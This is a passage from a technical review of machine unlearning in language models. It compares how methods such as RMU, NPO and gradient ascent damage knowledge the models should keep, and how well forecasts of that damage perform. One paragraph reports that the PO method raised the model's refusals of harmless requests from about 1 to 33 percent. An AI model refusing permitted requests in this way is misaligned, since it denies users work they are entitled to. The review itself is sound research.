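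The second search could go further away. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They kept only the highest-reward questions and removed near-duplicates, which left 75 to 350 questions for each method.

A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many answers received the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. At most 1 percent of the original models' answers on either set received this grade.

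| Method | Lowest grade, questions near the forget set | Lowest grade, questions from the second search | MMLU accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The 98.7 percent means that the model failed 74 of 75 questions that the search had selected because they made it fail, so it does not estimate how many harmless questions RMU damages. The figures for nearby questions are more informative, since nobody used the unlearned model's answers to choose those questions, but they apply only to questions built around keywords from the forget set.

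MMLU scores barely reflected the damage, partly because most of the test's subjects are far from the forget set. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so a model may still pick the right option when it can no longer write a coherent answer. Scores on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, fell clearly for the three methods applied to the harmful examples. With LLMU, the score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 10. TruthfulQA scores rose under these three methods, probably because they used TruthfulQA as their retain set.

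Many of the failures were incoherent answers rather than lost facts. When Ko and colleagues asked the GAKL model how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, it repeated the word "here". The RMU model produced sentence fragments when asked how virology relates to medicine. A forecast based on counts of supporting documents cannot predict this kind of failure because it assumes that the model can still write an answer.

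The methods also left holes in different subjects. For RMU, the second search mostly found questions about viruses, vaccines and diagnostics, which a forecaster could have flagged because their subjects resemble those in the forget set. For the other methods, it found questions about cooking, folklore and entertainment, which a forecaster relying on that resemblance would have missed. The forget sets differed too, so the algorithms may not be the only reason.

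The damage also depended heavily on when unlearning stopped. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 4 percent of the forget-set prompts, and 0.6 percent of its answers to nearby questions received the lowest grade. After 740 steps, it no longer gave harmful answers to the forget-set prompts, but 38.5 percent of its answers to nearby questions received the lowest grade.

Those results come from a version of LLMU that adjusts small matrices added to the model. When Ko and colleagues adjusted all the parameters instead, with a lower learning rate, about 21 to 24 percent of answers to nearby questions received the lowest grade. The average grade on nearby questions had a standard deviation of about 2 points across repeated runs, so repeating the same removal can cause quite different amounts of damage.

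The damage was hard to repair afterwards. Further training on the failed questions improved the answers but also brought back harmful answers to 10 or 90 percent of the forget-set prompts, depending on the training method. Ko and colleagues then added failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the original model. Over three rounds, the share of nearby questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6. They therefore argue that researchers should try to predict which harmless knowledge is at risk before removing anything.

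### Models that handle images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same problem in models that answer questions about pictures. It builds harmless tasks around phrases and structures from the answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or "fill A with B", so its test questions resemble the forget set in form instead of subject.

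The unlearning method RMU, used to remove unsafe answers from the public model LLaVA-1.5-7B, cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 65 percent to zero. The model scored about the same or slightly better on two of three standard benchmarks, and fell from 39.6 to 31.7 on the third. On the new test, however, the average quality of its answers fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Another method, PO, reduced quality to 3.96 and raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from about 1 percent to 33 percent.

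Some methods caused damage that was easy to detect. NPO, for example, reduced all three standard benchmark scores to zero. KL minimisation reduced answer quality to 2.85 but removed very little, since 60 percent of the harmful requests still succeeded.

These results suggest that a forecaster should compare the wording of texts as well as their subjects. A cooking recipe may share many phrases with instructions for making a weapon, even though they have little subject matter in common. Anyone with the texts could count those phrases, but You and colleagues did not test whether the counts predict the damage.

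### Harm near the forget set

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures how damage changes with distance from the target. It starts from 584 topics connected with biological threats and uses about 353,000 questions generated from Wikipedia articles at various distances from those topics. It measures distance with a separate embedding model.

In tests of eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell most near the target and generally fell less with distance from it. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared damage in the forget set, the same subject and distant subjects. But the relationship between distance and accuracy differed between methods, and two methods caused large losses at every distance. Text similarity can therefore help predict where the damage will be greatest, but predicting its size and spread also requires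 knowing the method.

Distance can also be measured using the model's activations. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) represented each retained example by the model's activations on it before unlearning. They calculated its distance from the forget set, adjusting for how much the forget set varies in each direction. After unlearning, the model's answers changed most on the examples closest to the forget set.

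Xu and colleagues used these distances to protect the examples at risk by sampling them more often during unlearning. This raised the retention score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting stayed about the same. The order of the distances hardly changed during unlearning (rank correlation 0.998), so a developer could calculate the distances beforehand. This takes a single pass over the retained examples but requires the trained model.

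*GONE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual facts. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer differed by 10 percent between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forget set and the quarter least similar.

Xu and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation by Dolgova and Stich, who analysed gradient ascent in linear regression. A linear model multiplies each feature of an example by a parameter and adds up the results. If the developer deletes one example with features x_f, every step of gradient ascent moves the parameters along x_f. The prediction for a retained example with features x_q changes only to the extent that x_q points in the same direction. Compared with retraining, the expected extra loss on the retained example is approximately:

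extra loss ≈ c × (x_q · x_f)²

The constant c depends on the deleted example, the noise in the data, and the number and size of the steps, but not on the retained example. Doubling the overlap therefore quadruples the extra loss.

Training on the retain set only partly solves the problem. Dolgova and Stich also analysed a method that gives forget-set examples random labels while training on all the retained data. In their idealised setting, the unlearned model eventually agrees with a retrained model on every retained training example but can still disagree on new examples that overlap with the forget set. A developer who trains on every available immunology article during unlearning could still find damage on new immunology questions.

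The experiment used an unlearning algorithm to remove half of the pictures of couches from what an image classifier with 100 categories had learned. The table shows how the classifier's accuracy then differed from that of a model retrained without those pictures, which isolates the damage added by the algorithm.

| Method | All retained pictures | Retained pictures of couches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −1.3 points | −33.1 points |
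| Unlearning with influence functions | −0.3 points | −25.0 points |
| Random labels | −5.3 points | −11.4 points |
| Local teacher | −0.5 points | −2.2 points |

Dolgova and Stich propose an improvement that replaces the random labels with the predictions of a local teacher, a small model trained only on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones. They also describe how to find the knowledge at risk with little compute. They take one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the model, group the retained examples by similarity to the forget set, and check which groups lose accuracy.

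In linear regression the features are part of the data, so anyone with the data can calculate the overlap. A language model learns its own features during training. If the same text always led to the same features, the data would in principle be enough to predict the damage from a given algorithm. Otherwise, the same algorithm could cause different damage in two models trained on identical text.

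### Six models trained on the same text

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this directly. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, but varied how entangled biology was with other subjects, meaning how much structure these areas of knowledge shared inside the model.

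The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7 percent of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were the adjacent knowledge, and everything else was the retain set. To vary the entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues used a training method by Shilov and colleagues that confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small group of parameters. They gave one model ordinary training throughout and used this method on the others for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps.

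They checked the result by comparing the models' final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. By all three measures, the two sets of activations moved further apart as the share of special training increased. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent, so the six models fell roughly into a more entangled group and a less entangled one.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about how it had been trained:

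- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on tokens that the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text.
- Weight divergence moves the parameters away from their original values while training on retained text. It does not use the biology articles at all.
- RMU scrambles the activations on biology articles and preserves them on retained text.

None of the unlearning methods used the adjacent articles for training. Wybitul and colleagues ran each method with several settings and five random seeds, then compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows the rise in loss on other subjects in the model with ordinary training, divided by the rise in the least entangled models.

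| Method | Retain set | Adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times | Same order of models, but small differences |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models separated into the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements. For weight divergence, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. For RMU, the model with 20 percent special training did about as well as the least entangled models. The losses on retained text under RMU were tiny for every model, so a fourfold difference between them may not matter to a developer.

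Word counts, co-occurrence counts and text similarities were the same for all six models. A predictor based only on those statistics would give the same forecast for each model, even if the planned unlearning method were added as an input. If the true rise in loss is 0.01 in one model and 0.04 in another, a forecast of 0.02 is double the true value for the first and half the true value for the second. Improving the text statistics could not remove both errors.

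This limits forecasts of how much damage will occur more than forecasts of which subjects will be damaged most. Adjacent knowledge might be the most vulnerable in every model even if the amount of damage varies fourfold between models. The experiment did not rank individual subjects, so it does not show whether the ranking also depends on the model.

It also doesn't prove that entanglement alone caused the differences. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models. That would affect the explanation of the damage but not the conclusion about data-only forecasts, since the training text was identical either way. The comparison also used only one trained model at each level, so its five seeds measure variation in unlearning but not in the original training. And the models started with different losses on biology, so an equal rise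 in loss may not mean that they lost an equal share of their knowledge.

### Whether ordinary models differ as much

One reply is that few developers train models this way. Wybitul and colleagues deliberately created large differences in entanglement, and models trained by ordinary methods might vary much less. A forecast based on text could then work well if researchers had measured the usual damage in similar models.

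Rinberg and colleagues report results that support this reply. They repeated their test of one unlearning method, ELM, on four models and of another, RMU, on two. For each method, the curves relating damage to distance were nearly identical across models, even though the models ranged from 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, one of the four models, Zephyr-7B, is a further-trained version of another, Mistral-7B. The curves are also averages over hundreds of topics, so they could hide differences between models in how much a particular subject is damaged.

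You et al. found less agreement between models. With the same forget set, KL minimisation reduced answer quality from 7.17 to 2.85 in LLaVA-1.5-7B but only from 7.19 to 7.13 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The method alone therefore cannot always determine the damage. The models' different training data might explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues varied only the order of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned five public models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, maths problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They trained four versions of each model, introducing the refusals first, second, third or last, and then used unlearning to remove them. In the two largest models, the resulting change in accuracy on school maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions. Some versions that made nearly identical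 predictions before unlearning behaved differently once it began.

Models are normally trained in stages, so this is evidence that ordinary models can vary too. But Yu and colleagues compared the versions after the same amount of unlearning, without matching how much each had forgotten. Versions that learned the refusals last usually forgot them most slowly, so some of the difference in maths may reflect how much each version had forgotten. A developer also knows the order of training, and a forecaster could include it as an input, although simple counts leave it out.

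A more direct test would be to train several models by ordinary methods on the same text in the same stages, changing only the random seed. Researchers would then make each model forget the same subject to the same degree and compare the damage. If the damage differed by only a few percent between models, a forecaster could ignore the individual model with little loss of accuracy. If it differed several-fold, a useful forecast of its size would require measurements from the model itself.

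## Predictors fitted before unlearning is run

Calibration runs are one way to get measurements from the model itself. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su and colleagues measured the harm from many small removals, then fitted a formula that uses only statistics of the text to predict the harm from the next removal.

### A hundred small removals

They embedded passages from Wikipedia and clustered them into ten well-separated subjects. From each subject they drew ten forget sets of 50 passages, along with other passages for testing. They unlearned each of the 100 forget sets, starting from the original model each time, and measured how perplexity changed on test passages from all ten subjects. They did this for two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three algorithms (gradient ascent, NPO, and a form of self-distillation called UNDIAL), for a total of 600 unlearning runs.

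The 100 forget sets were drawn from only ten subjects. The smallest subject had 202 passages, so its ten sets of 50 must overlap heavily. The results are better treated as covering ten subjects than as covering 100 independent removals.

For each pair of a forget set and a test set, Su and colleagues computed 80 features. Some measure a property of one set, such as how long its passages are, how varied its vocabulary is, or how similar its passages are to one another. Others compare the two sets, and the most important of these is the distance between the sets' average embeddings.

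They then fitted three kinds of predictor to the measured damage. Ridge regression uses a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. XGBoost also uses decision trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

### The damage ratio

The predictors forecast a ratio instead of the damage itself:

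damage ratio = log(perplexity on the test set after ÷ before) / log(perplexity on the forget set after ÷ before)

This ratio is the rise in loss on harmless text divided by the rise in loss on the text the developer wanted to remove (the forget set), because the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss. A ratio of 0 means the loss on harmless text did not change, and a ratio of 1 means it rose as much as the loss on the forget set. The table shows the ratio calculated from the average results for Llama with gradient ascent.

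| Text | Perplexity multiplied by | Rise in loss | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1.65 | 1 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Distant subjects | 2.42 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Gradient ascent was therefore not very selective. Even on distant subjects, the loss rose more than half as much as on the forget set.

A developer can estimate the damage from a forecast ratio only if they also know how far the loss on the forget set will rise. They could set that rise in advance by choosing when to stop unlearning. If they stop at a rise of 0.5, a ratio of 0.54 implies that the loss on distant subjects will rise by 0.27, which is an increase of about 31 percent in perplexity. This assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout unlearning, but Su and colleagues fitted their predictors only to the results of finished runs.

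The ratio is also unstable when unlearning barely works. With NPO and UNDIAL, average perplexity on the forget set rose by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65. A factor of 1.05 corresponds to a rise of about 0.05 in the forget-set loss, so an error of 0.01 in the test-set loss changes the ratio by about 0.2.

Perplexity may also exaggerate how much usable knowledge is lost outside the forget set. When Su and colleagues quizzed the Llama model, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on distant subjects. The last two drops are 0.39 and 0.31 times the drop on the forget set, whereas perplexity on the same texts gives ratios of 0.78 and 0.52. A developer who cares about correct answers would need a predictor fitted to accuracy.

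### How well the forecasts did

Su and colleagues first tested the predictors on nine of the ten subjects. They fitted the predictors to removals from eight subjects and forecast removals from the ninth, repeating this until they had forecast each of the nine. They then forecast removals from the tenth subject, which they had not used for fitting. The table shows R squared for the random forest in both tests, and the range across all three predictors for the tenth subject.

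| Model and algorithm | Nine subjects in turn | Tenth subject | Tenth subject, all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

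The results on the nine subjects are good. For Llama with gradient ascent, the random forest's typical error was 0.06, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in the true ratios, inferred from the errors and R squared.

The tenth subject was harder to predict, except with UNDIAL. The largest drop was for XGBoost on Qwen with gradient ascent, from 0.87 to 0.26. Its average error there was 0.107 and its root-mean-square error 0.117. The two are close only when most errors are about the same size, as they would be if nearly all the forecasts were too high or nearly all too low. That fits Su and colleagues' observation that the order of the forecasts for Qwen stayed reliable while their size drifted. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set 12.85-fold on average, so an error of 0.107 in the ratio misjudges perplexity on the harmless text by about 31 percent.

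In all six combinations of model and algorithm, the predictor that did best on the nine subjects was not the best on the tenth, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the best predictor on the nine. One extra subject is too few to show whether a drop like Qwen's is typical.

These tests always use a new forget set, but apparently not always new harmless text. Su and colleagues measured every removal on test passages from all the subjects, so a predictor could learn that the model gets worse on certain passages no matter what the developer removes. This would help a developer who wants to protect the same subjects every time, but forecasts might be less accurate for a harmless subject that nobody measured during calibration.

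### Two sets of rank correlations

Su and colleagues suggest using the forecasts mainly to rank pairs of forget set and test set by risk, so the rank correlations matter more than R squared. But the correlations they report are inconsistent. In the text, the best rank correlations for the nine-subject test reach 0.93 with gradient ascent and range from 0.86 to 0.90 with UNDIAL. A table for the Llama model gives 0.54 with gradient ascent, 0.56 with NPO and 0.59 with UNDIAL, under what they describe as the same protocol.

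The conflict is clearest for UNDIAL, because the range of 0.86 to 0.90 covers both models. The R squared of 0.85 for Llama with UNDIAL supports the higher figures. That R squared implies a linear correlation of at least 0.92 between forecast and outcome, and a rank correlation as low as 0.59 would be unusual with it.

The table may use a different calculation, such as ranking the test sets separately for each forget set and averaging the results. If so, the lower figures are the relevant ones for a developer who has already chosen what to remove and wants to know which harmless subjects are most at risk. The current version of the paper gives both sets of figures without explaining the difference.

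A second inconsistency matters to developers choosing between forget sets. Su and colleagues write that the damage varied 2.15-fold across the 100 forget sets for Llama with gradient ascent. But they give the same figure for the gap between the forget set and distant subjects, and it is correct for that gap (5.20 / 2.42 = 2.15). The variation between forget sets may therefore be larger or smaller than 2.15-fold, and if it is small, choosing a different forget set would not reduce the damage much.

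### What the distance between centres leaves out

The table with the lower figures reports a control in which Su and colleagues refitted the predictors for Llama using only features that compare the centres of the two sets. With gradient ascent, the rank correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for all 80 features. With NPO it was 0.35 compared with 0.56, and with UNDIAL the two were about equal. The table conflicts with the text, but both columns come from the same table, so the comparison between them is probably sound. Much of the predictive power comes from the fact that unlearning does more damage to nearby subjects.

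The theory of Dolgova and Stich suggests why centres might not be enough. For a linear classifier, whose score for an example is a weighted sum of its features, they analysed unlearning with random labels. The random labels push the scores of the deleted examples towards zero. Without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the parameters, the score of a retained example then differs from its score in a retrained model by:

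difference = a₁ × (change in score of deleted example 1) + a₂ × (change in score of deleted example 2) + ...

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights for adding and subtracting the deleted examples to get as close as possible to the retained example. A retained example that cannot be even partly built this way does not change.

Suppose the two deleted examples have features (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their centre is (1, 0). A retained example with features (0, 1) has zero cosine similarity with this centre, but its features equal half of the first deleted example's minus half of the second's. If unlearning moves the deleted examples' scores from 2 and −2 to zero, the retained example's score changes by ½ × (−2) − ½ × 2 = −2. The retained example is damaged as much as the deleted ones, which its similarity to the centre fails to predict.

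Unlearning a varied forget set can do damage in more directions than unlearning a uniform one, so one would expect it to cause more harm. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It unlearned sets of questions about different Wikipedia topics, after measuring how varied the model's activations were on each set. The more varied the activations, the worse the model did afterwards on the knowledge it should have kept. The model's confidence in its answers and the similarity of its gradients were not strongly correlated with the damage.

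They then used this result to reduce the damage by removing the most unusual 10 percent of questions from each forget set and unlearning the rest. This gave a better balance between forgetting and retained knowledge than removing random questions, whether they unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training the model to refuse. The model also largely forgot the removed questions, because the effect of unlearning the others spread to them. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the damage fell when they made the forget set less varied.

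In Su and colleagues' ridge regression, the effect seems to go the other way, with higher damage ratios for forget sets whose passages closely resembled one another. Both studies may be right. Su and colleagues measured variety with a separate embedding model, while Patil and colleagues used the activations of the model they were about to change. The damage ratio also divides by the rise in loss on the forget set, which could reverse the pattern if uniform sets are harder or easier to forget. Many of the 80 features overlap, so the weight on each depends on which others are in the formula. A forecaster with only the text should not assume that a varied forget set is either safer or riskier.

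### What the calibration runs contribute

Su and colleagues fitted a separate set of predictors for each combination of model and algorithm, using the measured damage from 90 unlearning runs per combination. The predictors' fitted weights can therefore reflect properties of the model that can't be inferred from the text. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, damage differed by up to a factor of four between models trained on identical text, so a predictor fitted to one model could have been badly wrong about another.

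The damage ratio might carry over between models better than the damage itself. Gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set far more in Qwen than in Llama, and dividing by that rise removes some of the difference between the models. Su and colleagues also found that the same kinds of features mattered most for all three algorithms. The existing measurements are enough to test whether the ratio carries over, by fitting a predictor to the Llama runs and using it to forecast the Qwen runs.

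Without such transfer, the method saves compute only for a developer who expects many removals. Someone who wants to remove virology once can run the unlearning and measure the result, which takes one run instead of 90. A company that receives many deletion requests for the same model could reuse one calibration for all of them. Su and colleagues did not report how accuracy depends on the number of calibration runs, so far fewer might be enough.

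A virology forget set would also be far larger than 50 passages. Retraining a language model without 50 Wikipedia passages would hardly affect its other knowledge, so nearly all the damage in these experiments must come from the unlearning algorithms. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how well text features predict the damage from filtering.

### Forecasts from a few measured losses

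Another approach is to ignore the text and look for patterns in the damage. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) studies what models forget when developers fine-tune them on new tasks. This is ordinary training rather than unlearning, but it also damages knowledge nobody meant to remove.

They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on each of about 140,000 documents from its original training data. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. Jin and Ren tried to reproduce the table from a few numbers per row and column:

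rise in loss for task i on document j ≈ α₁ᵢβ₁ⱼ + α₂ᵢβ₂ⱼ + α₃ᵢβ₃ⱼ

The first term gives each task a strength α and each document a vulnerability β. Used alone, it predicts that every task harms the same documents most, and it explained more than half of the variation. Three terms explained at least 69 percent. Much of the damage therefore followed a simple pattern, in which some documents were fragile whatever the model learned next.

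With such a pattern, a developer can forecast a new row from a few of its entries. In an invented example, suppose removing bacteriology raised the loss on three immunology passages by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The developer then removes virology and finds a rise of 0.15 on the first passage. This is 1.5 times the earlier rise, so with a single term, the forecast for the other two is 0.3 and 0.6. Jin and Ren measured 30 documents for each new task and used those measurements to forecast the rest. This technique is called matrix completion, and online shops use it to guess which products a customer will like.

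For MPT, another 7-billion-parameter model, matrix completion had 25 percent less error than a predictor trained on text embeddings when the new tasks resembled earlier ones. For OLMo-7B the improvement was only 4 percent, and for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo there was practically none. The forecasts were still useful for choosing which old documents to mix into fine-tuning. When Jin and Ren favoured those with the highest forecast damage, the models usually forgot less than with random documents.

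The 30 measurements normally come from a model that has already finished fine-tuning, so the developer gets no advance warning from them. Jin and Ren also tried taking them after the first 10 percent of training, but this reduced forgetting in fewer cases. A developer could similarly run a tenth of the unlearning steps, test a few passages and decide whether to continue. Because testing a model takes far less compute than training it, someone worried about a thousand immunology passages could test them all. The forecast would therefore be worthwhile only for a very large collection of harmless text.

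Text similarity was almost useless for predicting damage in these experiments. In the smaller OLMo model, the similarity between a task and a document had a correlation with damage below 0.1 in absolute value, whether Jin and Ren compared words, embeddings or gradients. This appears to contradict Su and colleagues, who found that the distance between texts was the best single feature.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. A fine-tuning task such as summarising articles changes how a model responds, and the subject of the articles may hardly matter. Unlearning deliberately worsens the model's predictions on particular text, so passages that resemble that text are more likely to be damaged. Jin and Ren also forecast damage to single documents, where chance plays a larger part than in averages over 50 passages. Comparing the methods on equal terms would be easy, because Su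 and colleagues' measurements already form a table of removals and test sets to which matrix completion could be applied.

### Predicting whether the target is forgotten

Some predictors forecast how well unlearning will remove the forget set, not what else it will damage. For instance, *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, 2026) scores each example by the pathways inside the model that produce its answer. Examples that depend on longer pathways, which end closer to the model's output, are harder to unlearn. Computing the score requires the trained model.

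How often a fact appears in the training data can also predict this difficulty. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some shown ten times as often as others. They then used unlearning to stop the models from answering questions about either the common or the rare biographies. After gradient ascent, a 20-million-parameter model could no longer answer either kind of question. But when asked to continue a biography from its beginning, it scored about 20 points higher on the common biographies than on the rare ones, so it still retained some of what it had seen more often.

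They found the same relationship in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared within 200 tokens of each other, then used unlearning to remove either common or rare pairs from the model. Unlearning removed rare pairs more thoroughly than common ones for the same loss of other abilities.

That comparison links difficulty to side effects, although Krishnan and colleagues did not try to forecast harm to individual subjects. For example, if unlearning raises the loss on harmless text by 0.2 in two cases, but raises the loss on the forget set by 1.0 for rare facts and 0.5 for common ones, the damage ratios are 0.2 and 0.4. A developer who requires the same amount of forgetting in both cases would probably have to unlearn common facts for longer and accept more damage elsewhere. Su and colleagues did not include corpus frequency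 among their features, and they could not have counted it exactly for Llama or Qwen because those models' training data is not public. It would be an obvious feature to add for a developer who has the corpus.

Krishnan and colleagues also measured harm to other abilities. As unlearning continued in OLMo-7B, answers to unrelated questions got worse, but scores on shortened versions of two multiple-choice tests did not fall. A predictor fitted to those multiple-choice scores would have predicted no damage.

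Counts of which names appear together can also describe how closely a fact is linked to others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built one network of names from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators, joining names that appear together. They chose the most central names as anchors and scored each question by the names it mentions:

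link score = sum over the names in the question of (number of mentions × 0.85^steps)

Here "steps" is the number of links from the name to the nearest anchor. A question that mentions one anchor and one name two steps away, once each, scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations between score and correctness of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then applied two unlearning algorithms to every model. After the first, which trains the model to continue the unwanted text with generic details, the correlation stayed positive at 0.16 to 0.33. After the second, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on retained text, the correlation was negative in both subjects and all four models, at −0.14 to −0.25, so facts with more links now tended to be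 less likely to survive.

Shah and colleagues suggest that closely linked facts share parameters, so gradient ascent on one also damages the others. To check that the links mattered, they rewrote questions to mention more or fewer names, and the models' accuracy changed in the direction the correlations predicted. But replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill also makes a question more specific, so the link score was not the only thing that changed. Questions phrased as if an authority were asking did not fit the pattern. They had the highest average link scores, yet the models that had undergone gradient ascent answered them correctly more often than plain questions in all eight comparisons. The correlation was still negative within each style of phrasing, and some styles affected accuracy even when Shah and colleagues held the link score fixed.

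Shah and colleagues also fitted a predictor of which questions a model would still answer correctly. Given one question that was answered correctly and one that was not, the best version ranked them in the right order 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure overstates how well the links predict which answers stay correct after unlearning, because a third of the answers came from the original models. The predictor's inputs included which unlearning algorithm, if any, had been applied, so it could score well partly by predicting that the original models would do better.

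The predictor forecasts what remains of the forget set, so a developer can't use it to predict harm to immunology. But the change of sign suggests that either kind of predictor may be wrong when reused with a different algorithm. A developer who fitted one to the milder algorithm and then switched to gradient ascent would expect closely linked facts to survive best, when they were the most likely to be lost.
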